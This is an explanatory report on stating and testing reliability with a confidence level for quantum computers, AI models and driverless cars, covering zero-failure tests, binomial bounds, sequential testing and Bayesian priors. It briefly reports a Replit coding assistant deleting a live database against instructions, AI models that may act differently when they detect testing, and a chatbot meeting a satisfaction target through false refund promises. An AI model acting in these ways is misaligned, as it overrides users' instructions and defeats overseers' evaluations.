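# Reliability with a stated confidence level as a requirement for quantum computers and AI systems

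## What the requirement asks for

Reliability engineering deals with how often systems fail. Its requirements often include two numbers. A typical requirement is that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A demand is an occasion when the system has to do its job, such as when a reactor overheats and needs to be shut down, or when a customer asks a chatbot a question. The 1 in 1,000 limits how often the system may fail, and the 95% sets how strong the evidence must be that the system meets that limit. "Reliability with a stated confidence level" describes such requirements but is not an established term.

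Regulators already write reliability requirements of this kind. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Demonstrating Reliability of Emergency-Use Injectors* (2020), a draft guidance from the US regulator of medicines, recommends that injectors for emergencies such as severe allergic reactions work 99.999% of the time, with 95% confidence. The patient gets one chance, and nobody can test a single-use injector beforehand. The FDA judged that a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would probably harm too many patients and might lead to recalls, while requiring 1 in 1,000,000 could cause drug shortages, so it chose 1 in 100,000. In Britain, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, treats 1 failure in 10,000 demands as the best claim anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. Applying this kind of requirement to quantum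 computers and AI models is harder, first because the short statement of it is incomplete.

### Five parts of a reliability statement

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, imagines a company whose chatbot answers billing questions. The company accepts a given version only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the chance of a serious failure, per billing-dispute conversation, is below 2.5%. With the stricter figure of 1 in 1,000, a complete statement for that chatbot could read:

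> Across the company's actual mix of customers and disputes, version 7 gives materially wrong advice, discloses private account information or falsely reports a dispute as resolved in at most 1 conversation in 1,000, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the testers drew their conversations independently from that mix, that the graders judged them correctly and that nobody has changed the system since the test.

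To meet the requirement, a claim must state a property, the conditions of use, a reliability, a confidence level and the assumptions it depends on.

The *property* is the rule that separates success from failure. Somebody has to write it down before the test. Otherwise "fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000" means nothing, because whoever reviews the results can reclassify an awkward one as acceptable. Whoever writes the property for a chatbot must decide, for example, whether handing the customer over to a human is a failure. Zhao cites work on several families of language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in which the versions tuned to follow instructions were right more often, but also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Whether such a version is more reliable than its predecessor depends on how the property classifies "I don't know". It also depends on the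 graders, because the people in that study overlooked some of the errors.

*Conditions of use* are the distribution of inputs and circumstances that the system will meet. Engineers call this the operational profile. It may seem odd to attach a probability to software at all, because a conventional program that fails on some input will fail on it every time. The answer in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a commentary on an international standard for safety electronics, is that the inputs themselves may arrive at random. In symbols, the probability of failure per demand is

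p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

where the sum runs over all possible demands x, P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. Change P and p changes, with the software untouched. Zhao gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another in an evaluation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. A user whose work resembles the easier test nine times in ten would see failures about 13% of the time. A user with the opposite mix would see them about 41% of the time. A single figure with no conditions of use attached is bound to be false for one of the two.

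The same weighting explains why counting bugs is a poor substitute. In a study of nine large IBM software products, which Zhao recounts, about a third of the observed faults each came up roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that comes up every five years prevents 0.2.

Without a *reliability* figure, the requirement is only a phrase like "highly reliable", which no test result can contradict. The *confidence level* is easier to overlook. STUK, the Finnish radiation and nuclear safety authority, quotes a national requirement that an emergency reactor shutdown fail less than once in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence". Because "good" is not given a number, two inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether the same test record was good enough. No failures in ten demands and none in ten thousand both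 give an observed failure rate of zero, but the second is much stronger evidence. Formally, the confidence level is the minimum share of repetitions in which the statistical procedure would give a true bound, if its assumptions hold. ONR takes failure probabilities at 95–99% confidence but notes that a plant's overall risk analysis typically uses best estimates, so the same system can properly have two different figures, and someone who sees only one needs to know which it is.

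A reliability statement can be false even when every number in it is calculated correctly, because its *assumptions* can be wrong. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested AI models that read hazard warnings off a chemicals regulator's web pages. They submitted nine substances ten times each to three models, making 270 calls, and had to discard three. Asking about acetone for the tenth time is not much like asking about a new substance, so they put the effective number of independent tests somewhere between 9 and 267. Their calculation treated every call as independent, so, as they acknowledge, their ranges are probably too narrow. Updates are also a problem, because if a company changes the model, or the instructions and documents it works from, the old figure describes a system no longer in use.

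### Per demand, per hour, per mission

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, ties reliability to a given interval, whose units engineers should state clearly. The interval can be measured in hours, operating cycles or distance travelled, for example.

A failure rate per demand suits a system that acts only when called on, and a rate per hour suits one that controls something continuously. The hourly rate is the probability of failure per demand multiplied by the number of demands per hour. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands will fail about once in a thousand years if it gets one demand a year, and about once an hour if it gets a thousand demands an hour. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, apply this to an automatic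 valve that releases gas to a flare and has a mechanical backup. If pressure triggers the valve twice a year, it is allowed to fail once in 200 triggers. At twenty triggers a year, the limit has to be once in 2,000 to keep the yearly risk the same.

*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies time-based measures, such as the mean time between failures, to AI services, using status data from platforms such as OpenAI's. These measures are a sensible way to describe outages, but wrong answers from a running service need to be measured as a rate per demand.

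A rate per mission is the chance of completing a whole job. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) ask for the probability that safety-critical software handles its next m demands without failure. If the software fails on each demand independently with probability p, that probability is (1 − p)^m, which is 37% when p = 0.001 and m = 1,000. A vendor can therefore truthfully quote a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per step for a machine that usually fails to finish a thousand-step job. Both quantum computations and AI tasks can have a great many steps.

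### Accuracy, robustness, security and safety

Benchmark accuracy is the share of right answers on a fixed set of questions, whereas reliability concerns future demands on the system. Benchmark designers often choose hard questions on purpose. Zhao compares such testing to a driving lesson, where the instructor keeps returning to the difficult manoeuvres. An examiner wants to see something closer to ordinary driving. A benchmark score can support a reliability statement only if someone shows that the questions match the intended use.

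Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions vary. In one experiment that Zhao cites, changing a prompt's formatting but not its meaning shifted a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. How much this sensitivity reduces reliability depends on how many users write prompts in the formats that lower accuracy, which the experiment did not measure.

Some researchers use "reliability" more broadly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score AI systems on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and deliberately separate these from accuracy. They ran 15 models on two benchmarks, five times per task, and found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of releases, though accuracy rose considerably. The finding is useful but can't be converted into a failure rate. Their score for consistent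 outcomes is (2s − 1)², averaged over tasks, where s is the success rate on a task. A system that fails a task all five times therefore gets full marks for consistency on that task, while a statement like the one about the chatbot would count five failures.

A reliability figure applies to a particular distribution of demands, but in security an attacker can choose the demands. If a chatbot fails on 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests and an attacker learns which ones, the chatbot may fail on every request the attacker sends, even though the figure is still correct for ordinary users.

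Reliability differs from safety, which is about harm. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a system can fail often and still be safe, if its design makes every failure harmless. It can also meet a reliability target and be unsafe, if its rare failures are catastrophic. It is worse if the specified property is wrong, because a system can then meet it every time and testing won't reveal the mistake. If the billing chatbot were required to leave customers satisfied, it could succeed 999 times in 1,000 by promising everyone a refund the company would never pay. Rabanser and colleagues similarly warn that an AI system can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals its user does not share. *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, a discussion paper from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for trust, since the specification also has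 to be right.

### Quantum computers and AI models

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has a state described by two complex numbers, the amplitudes α and β, with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the original state. Describing n qubits generally takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, which quickly becomes too many for an ordinary computer to track as n grows. A gate is an operation that changes the amplitudes, and a circuit is a sequence of gates. A good quantum algorithm arranges the gates so that the amplitudes of wrong answers largely cancel. *The Need for Quantitative Resilience Models and Metrics in Classical-Quantum Computing Systems* (Núñez-Corrales, 2026) reduces the programmer's work to preparing a state, running the program and measuring the result. Each pass through these steps is called a shot.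 Even a perfect machine can give different outputs on successive shots, because each measurement is a random draw.

In a real quantum computer, heat, stray fields and imprecise control pulses add noise that shifts the amplitudes away from their intended values. Núñez-Corrales gives a typical error rate of 10⁻¹⁸ for single bits in the largest conventional computers. For quantum hardware, rates below 10⁻⁴ are desirable, and one notable result reached 10⁻⁷.

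Physicists often report fidelity, a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the quantum state produced matches the intended one. Cui, Du and Sun (2023) argue in *Quantum Reliability* that fidelity compares two states and can miss how a device lost control along the way. They add that engineers cannot simply sort qubits into working and failed ones, because no measurement perfectly distinguishes quantum states that partly overlap. Users can more practically define the required property in terms of measured outputs. If a circuit should return one particular answer, any shot (a single run of the circuit) that returns something else is a failure. If the task is to draw samples from a distribution, a single shot usually cannot show whether the machine is right, so the property has to concern the distribution as a whole.

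Current AI models get their behaviour from training. Engineers choose a model's general structure, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs score well on examples or some other measure of success. Nobody specifies what the model should do with each input, so there is no list of intended behaviours to check it against. Language models also produce text by drawing each word, or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution. Setting the temperature to zero turns this randomness off. Rabanser and colleagues did so wherever the provider allowed it and still saw results differ between runs, which they attributed to causes such as rounding and server load.

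An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It takes an action, such as reading a web page, editing a file or issuing a refund, then uses the result to choose the next one. An early mistake can spoil everything after it, and some actions can't be undone. For example, Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database against instructions. It is therefore natural to require that an agent complete the whole task reliably.

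This report treats quantum computers and AI systems together, though they have almost nothing in common physically, because both give outputs that may be wrong at random and people want both for tasks whose answers are hard to check. Some answers are easy to check. For example, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them. When users can check answers easily, they can discard wrong ones and try again, so a modest failure rate does little harm. There may be no such check for the simulation of a complicated molecule or a long piece of research by an AI agent. Users then have to rely on the reliability figure, and the testers who produced it had the same difficulty telling which outputs were failures.

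The main difference between quantum computers and AI systems is that an AI model may detect signs that it is being tested and change its behavior. Even a large and carefully drawn sample can then misrepresent what the model will do in use. A quantum computer's noise drifts with temperature and calibration, but the machine does not behave differently because it is being evaluated.

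## How tests support a reliability figure

The simplest evidence for a reliability figure is an unbroken run of successful tests. If a system passes each test with probability r, independently of earlier tests, its chance of passing n in a row is rⁿ. A system that is 95% reliable has about a 60% chance of passing ten tests in a row, so ten passes are poor evidence that a system is more than 95% reliable. A 95% reliable system has less than a 5% chance of passing 59 in a row.

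To claim a reliability of at least r at confidence level c, testers need a run so long that a system with reliability r would complete it with probability no more than 1 − c. A worse system would have an even smaller chance. Setting rⁿ equal to 1 − c and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(r)

rounded up to a whole number. At 95% confidence, this comes to 59 clean tests for a reliability of 0.95, 299 for 0.99 and 2,995 for 0.999. A failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million. The billing chatbot with its limit of 1 failure in 1,000 conversations would therefore need 2,995 clean ones. A nuclear shutdown system at ONR's limit of 1 in 10,000 would need about 30,000 clean demands, and a manufacturer that relied on test firings alone to meet the FDA's figure would have to fire about 300,000 injectors.

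Because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for a small failure rate p, the required number of tests n is about 3/p. Equivalently, after n tests without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/n at 95% confidence, which is known as the "rule of three". Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer, since going from 95% to 99% only raises the 3 to 4.6. Going down to 50% lowers it to 0.7, and Kalra and Paddock (2016) note in *Driving to Safety*, a report on driverless cars from the research organisation RAND, that the car industry sometimes settles for 50% when testing components.

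### When some tests fail

Most systems fail now and then during a long test. The usual bound for that case, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, follows the same logic. If the testers saw k failures in n tests, they look for the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have had a probability of only 1 − c:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − c, summing from i = 0 to k

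Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. Any higher failure rate would make such a good result even less likely, so p is the upper bound. With k = 0, the formula shrinks to the zero-failure rule. The number of tests needed at 95% confidence grows with each failure:

| Reliability to be shown | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
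| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

One failure in 93 tests is an observed failure rate of 1.1%, but it only supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is 5% or less, because a less reliable system could also have failed just once by luck.

Testers might reasonably choose a longer test that tolerates some failures, because a zero-failure test also rejects many good systems. A system that fails only 1% of the time, five times better than a 5% limit, still has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 tests. The same system has an 87% chance of passing a 124-test plan that allows up to two failures. It would need a failure rate of about 1 in 1,150 to have a 95% chance of passing the 59-test plan, which allows none. A company that wants to demonstrate a reliability figure by testing therefore has to build a system considerably better than the figure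 or pay for a longer test.

### Deciding when to stop

These bounds hold only if the testers fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose a company needs 59 clean tests and starts again from zero whenever the system fails. If the system fails once in 10 demands, twice as often as the requirement allows, it will still eventually pass 59 tests in a row, after about 5,000 tests on average. The company can then show a regulator 59 genuine successes and a correct calculation, even though the system does not meet the requirement.

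Keeping every failure in the count is more honest but doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the company runs 59 tests and passes the system if there are no failures. Otherwise it continues to 93 tests in total and allows one failure, and if there are more, it continues to 124 and allows two. Each of these rules alone would pass a system with a 5% failure rate no more than 5% of the time, but applying them in sequence passes it about 9% of the time, because the system gets three chances. Each further extension increases that percentage.

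The statistician Abraham Wald developed a remedy, sequential testing, during the Second World War. It lets testers check the results as they arrive, using a stopping rule that they fix beforehand and that accounts for the repeated checks. One version works like a bet. The tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 (about 1.042) after each success and by 0.01/0.05 (0.2) after each failure. Each factor is the probability of that outcome for a system that fails 1% of the time, divided by its probability for one that fails 5% of the time. If the true failure rate is 5%, the average factor is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1. The bet is then fair, so the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

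So the tester can check the score after every test, stop as soon as it reaches 20, and claim a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence. With no failures, this takes 73 tests, 14 more than the fixed plan of 59, in exchange for the freedom to stop early or carry on. Each failure adds about 40 tests. The 95% confidence does not hold if the tester picks the factors after seeing the results.

### What the calculation takes for granted

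All of these formulas assume that the tests are independent, that their inputs represent real use, that the system stays the same, and that somebody or something, which testers call an oracle, recognises each failure.

Dependence between tests can greatly reduce the evidence they provide. The chemical-hazard tests by Tunctürk and colleagues, for example, provided as much evidence as somewhere between 9 and 267 independent tests. With no failures, 267 independent tests would put the failure rate below 1.1% at 95% confidence, while nine would put it below 28%.

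For ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that engineers have managed to draw representative test cases under industrial conditions and later confirm the resulting predictions in operation. But Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. A company that tests its chatbot on American customers and then launches it in India would have to test it again on a sample of inputs from Indian customers.

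If the oracle misses some failures, the upper bound on the failure rate must be divided by the fraction it catches. For example, if graders catch only 60% of the chatbot's failures, 2,995 conversations in which they find no failure limit the rate of caught failures to 1 in 1,000, and the rate of all failures to about 1 in 600. This correction requires an estimate of how many failures the graders miss, which may not be available.

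Sometimes the oracle misses a failure because it checks for something else. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board about a driverless taxi run by Waymo. In January 2026 the taxi stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly replied that they were not, and the taxi drove past the bus's extended stop arms. No crash occurred, so anyone who measures safety by counting crashes will count that trip as a success.

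### What a fix does to the evidence

Suppose the billing chatbot fails for the first time in its 2,000th test conversation. The company fixes the fault and runs another 995 conversations without a failure. What reliability can the company now claim at 95% confidence?

If the company counts only the conversations since the fix, it has 995 clean tests and an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 330. If it counts everything, one failure in 2,995 conversations gives a bound of about 1 in 630, but this figure mixes the current chatbot with a version that no longer exists. If it drops the failure because it has dealt with the problem, it can report 2,995 clean conversations and a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. That figure assumes that the fix worked and broke nothing else, and only the 995 conversations since the fix provide evidence for that.

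Littlewood and Strigini take the strict view for safety-critical software. They argue that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to become confident in a fix seems to be running the program for a long time afterwards without trouble. The strict view is harder to dismiss after retraining a language model than after changing two lines in an isolated part of a program, because retraining can alter the model's answers to questions unrelated to the fault.

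Software engineers have tried to use the whole history of failures and fixes through "reliability growth" models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures. These models work reasonably well for modest targets. Littlewood and Strigini analyse test data from a command-and-control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 units of running time after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. Reaching the second figure took nearly twelve times as much total testing as reaching the first, for less than four times the reliability. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns keep diminishing because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less.

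### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation's best-known target allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini defend this as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and the computer held to this target is only one of many critical systems on board. Some targets are stricter, including a limit of one failure in a trillion hours for a processor on urban trains.

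By the rule of three, a billion-hour target needs 3 billion clean hours at 95% confidence. On a single computer that's about 340,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA considered a somewhat harder case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. The first failure would take 1,141,550 years on average with one unit under test, and 114 years with 10,000 units. They add that budgets for such expensive systems rarely cover more than ten units, and that a single failure would give a very imprecise estimate anyway.

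Butler and Finelli found that reliability growth models didn't make it practical to test whether a program meets the target failure rate. They used records from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The chance of failure per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six. Even if that rate of improvement continued, the program would meet the target only after 23 removals, and at ten inputs a second the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure. The same calculation for five other programs gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected the argument that several separately written versions of a program would be reliable enough together, because nobody could test whether the versions fail independently at such low rates.

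Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, they derive a simple formula. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a thousand hours without a failure, there is therefore an even chance of a thousand more. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must already have watched a billion, or about 114,000 years. Different assumptions about the observer's initial beliefs change the details, but unless those beliefs are very strong, the observation time needed is still far longer than is practical.

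None of this rules out such reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which contained complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers learned how reliable the switches were by operating a great many of them, so this kind of evidence is little help in deciding whether to approve the first one.

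*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while another part of the standard notes the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability that way. Butler and Finelli saw two options, lowering the requirement to a level that tests can demonstrate or giving up on measuring it by experiment, and liked neither. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that safety engineers supplement tests with a near-complete understanding of how the system works and how it could cause harm. They consider such understanding infeasible for current AI, whose inner workings are produced by training, so the limits of testing matter more there.

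### The driverless-car record

Driverless cars are a good example of the rule because fatal road crashes are rare, but more frequent than one per billion hours. Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the zero-failure formula, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

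Estimating the death rate takes far longer than setting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would need to see about 96 deaths to know the rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are more common. Americans report 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match that rate.

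Kalra and Paddock's RAND report calculates its figure of 275 million miles with the exact zero-failure rule. It uses a formula based on the Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution only for cases with more than 30 failures. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that mileage estimates like RAND's rely on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. With no crashes, the formula would indeed give a margin of error of zero, as if the cars were certain never to crash, but the report does not use it in that case.

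Waymo's driverless taxis have now covered roughly the distance that Kalra and Paddock asked for. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo, and were adding more than 4 million miles a week. But the company accumulated those miles by running a taxi service, which supports Kalra and Paddock's argument that nobody could drive that far before releasing the cars to the public.

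The record also contains at least one death. An Arizona news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes the September 2025 crash. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit the rider and drove off. With one death in 271.3 million miles, the 95% bound is 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, whereas with none it would be 1.10, almost exactly the human rate. The human figure counts every death regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to count the motorcyclist too. A company could count only the deaths its cars cause, but it would need to write that rule down beforehand and find a human figure calculated the same way.

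More such cases will come up as the fleet grows. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports one in Dallas in August, after the period Waymo's figures cover.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance on comparable streets, a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. With 3 observed, the exact 95% upper bound on the expected number is 7.8. Even at that bound, the cars' rate would be about 13% of the human rate, if the human benchmark is accurate. The Gaussian formula gives a bound of 5.8, which is too optimistic. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report, so the count could rise, but only a large increase would change the conclusion.

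A short record without failures proves little about reliability. In Atlanta, Waymo counted no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. Drivers with the average human crash rate would also have none over that distance about 30% of the time. At 95% confidence, the Atlanta record alone is compatible with a serious-crash rate two and a half times the human one.

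Outside researchers have checked part of Waymo's safety record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, studied about 50 million driverless miles and found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, counting all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police.

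That second comparison depended on human judgement, because companies have to report even trivial bumps and the researchers had to decide which crashes met the standard. They decided that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles did. The results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't have to publish their driverless mileage.

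Waymo's figures cover only certain streets and a service that keeps changing. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and in May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in several cities to fix how the cars handled construction sites. Under the strict view of fixes, the miles driven before each such change are evidence about an earlier system. Few people would discard 271 million miles for that reason, and they probably shouldn't, but keeping them requires judging that the changes made the cars no worse.

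### Getting more from fewer tests

Engineers have several ways to ease the burden of testing. The most obvious is to test faster than real time. In Butler and Finelli's formula, the testing time is roughly

R · K · t / P

where R is the time that one test takes, K is the number of demands per hour, t is the length of the mission in hours and P is the permitted probability of failure during it. A flight-control computer that handles ten inputs a second, at a tenth of a second per test, needs its million years. If a system gets one demand a day and each test still takes a tenth of a second, the same target takes 1.32 years. At one demand a month, it takes 16 days.

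Few systems are so convenient to test. Butler and Finelli point out that systems with infrequent demands usually take longer to process each one, and that somebody also has to check whether the answer was right. For AI models, the checking is likely to take more time than the processing. A company can run 3,000 chatbot conversations at the same time, but carefully reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 500 hours.

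Makers of physical parts can also speed up a test by increasing the stress, for instance by running a component hotter than it will run in use. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this works for software, which tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events and often has no single stress that testers could increase.

Importance sampling concentrates the tests on dangerous situations. Testers draw inputs from a distribution Q in which those situations are common, then weight each failure by P(x)/Q(x), the ratio of the input's probability in real use to its probability in the test. The weighted average is still an estimate of the failure rate in real use. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars on 1 trip in 100,000. If a car handles 3,000 realistic simulations of this without a failure, its failure rate in that situation is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. With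 the same confidence, it fails in this way on fewer than 1 in 100 million trips. Showing this without importance sampling would take 300 million trips without such a failure.

The saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous and how often they occur. If children run out ten times as often as assumed, the true bound is ten times worse, and the 3,000 simulations give no information about failures on an empty road. The method works best when engineers understand what makes a system fail, and is least dependable for the kind of software that worried Littlewood and Strigini, where a harmless-looking input may cause a failure.

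Earlier evidence, such as the team's record on similar products, can help too. But Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who tests for a thousand hours and wants to predict a million hours must believe most of the prediction before the test begins.

The remaining option is to claim reliability over less operating time. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has a 99% chance of running another ten without failure, though the same record cannot support a prediction about the next million. A regulator could approve a system for a short period, or approve a small fleet, and extend the approval as the failure-free record grows.

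The risks of successive extensions add up, even though each extension looks safe. By the same formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only a 10% chance of reaching 10,000 without one, however many small steps the regulator uses. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this kind of learning by doing for new technologies when people can tolerate some failures and recover from them. They exclude systems whose failure would be irreversible, because the first failure could be the one the approval was meant to prevent.

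## What confidence means and what it does not

The 95% in a test plan describes how reliably the test catches a system that misses its requirement, not the chance that the system meets it. People also use "confidence" for several other quantities. Suppose version 7 of the billing chatbot has handled 2,995 test conversations without a failure, as the zero-failure rule requires for a limit of 1 in 1,000. The statistician reports 95% confidence. The product manager remembers that nine in ten earlier versions turned out slightly worse than the limit, and thinks there is a 78% chance that this one meets it. The chatbot, answering a question about one customer's refund, gives a 99% probability that its answer is correct. An outside auditor suspects that the test conversations were easier than real ones, and puts the chance that the company's whole case for launching is sound at 70%.

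These four figures could all be correct, because they describe different things. The statistician's 95% describes the test procedure. The manager's 78% is a credence, or degree of belief, about version 7, assuming the test was sound. The chatbot's 99% concerns a single answer. The auditor's 70% covers everything the launch decision depends on, including the statistician's assumptions. It would be a mistake to substitute one figure for another, for example by telling the board that version 7 is "95% certain" to meet its limit.

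### A procedure that ignores the data

A procedure for bounding failure rates can have a 95% confidence level without using the test results. For example, it could draw a random number and print "the failure rate is at most 100%" 19 times in 20, and "the failure rate is below zero" the rest of the time. The first statement is always true and the second is always false, so for any system the procedure gives a true bound in 95% of repetitions, which is the definition of a 95% confidence level.

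But nobody who reads the printout should be 95% sure of it, because any reader can tell for certain that the first statement is true and the second is false. The 95% level is correct for the procedure as a whole, but it does not measure how likely a particular result is to be true.

The same gap exists for the bounds that engineers actually use, which do depend on the data. Suppose a company wants to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but every version it tests fails in 1 of 800 conversations on average. About 2.4% of these versions will get through 2,995 conversations without a failure by luck, and the company will make the claim for each of them. The procedure is working as designed, because it gives a false bound in fewer than 5% of tests, but every claim the company makes is false. The confidence level limits the share of false claims among all the tests that the company runs, and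 a regulator may see only the tests it passes.

### From a clean record to a degree of belief

Calculating how likely a claim is, given the results, requires Bayes' rule and a prior, a probability distribution describing what someone believed before the test. The manager's prior comes from experience. Out of 1,000 versions like the company's earlier ones, 900 would fail once in 800 conversations and 100 would fail once in 10,000. About 21 of the 900 and 74 of the 100 would pass the test, so about 74 of the 95 versions that pass, or 78%, meet the limit.

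The conclusion depends heavily on the prior. A clean record is 31 times as likely from one of the better versions as from one of the worse ones, so it multiplies the prior odds of having a better version by 31. A manager who started at even odds would end up with a 97% probability of having a better version.

Someone with no track record to consult might treat every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 2,995 clean conversations, that person's credence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999²⁹⁹⁶, or 95%. This matches the confidence level almost exactly, which helps explain why confusing the two so often causes no trouble. But the prior is strange, because before the test it gives a 50% chance that the chatbot fails in most of its conversations and only a 0.1% chance that it meets the limit. Someone equally ignorant could instead treat each power of ten as equally likely, from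 one failure in a million up to certain failure. That prior gives a 50% chance of meeting the limit before the test and 99.7% after it.

The same record therefore supports 78%, 95% or 99.7% confidence, depending on the prior. Enough further testing would make the three figures converge, but when the target failure rate is very low, nobody can test enough to make the choice of prior unimportant.

### The worst prior that fits

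The manager may not be able to defend a complete prior. The evidence might show only that one version in ten fails at most once in 10,000 conversations, without showing how bad the others are. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) laid the groundwork for using such partial beliefs. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the result from the least favourable one.

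Under the least favourable prior, the nine in ten versions that break the chatbot's limit all have failure rates just above 1 in 1,000, which makes them as likely as possible to pass the test. About 5% of them would pass, compared with 74% of the good versions, so the credence that version 7 meets the limit is 62%. The manager can claim at least that much without guessing the bad versions' failure rates.

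The worst case depends on the question. Suppose the manager wants to know the chance that the very next conversation fails. Before any testing, the worst possibility is that the other nine versions in ten always fail, which makes the chance 90%. One clean conversation rules that out. After 2,995 of them, the worst possibility is a chatbot that fails often enough to matter but rarely enough to have passed the test. A formula that Salako and Muhammad derive for clean records gives this chatbot a failure rate of about 1 in 1,250 conversations, and the chance that the next conversation fails is then at most about 1 in 2,100.

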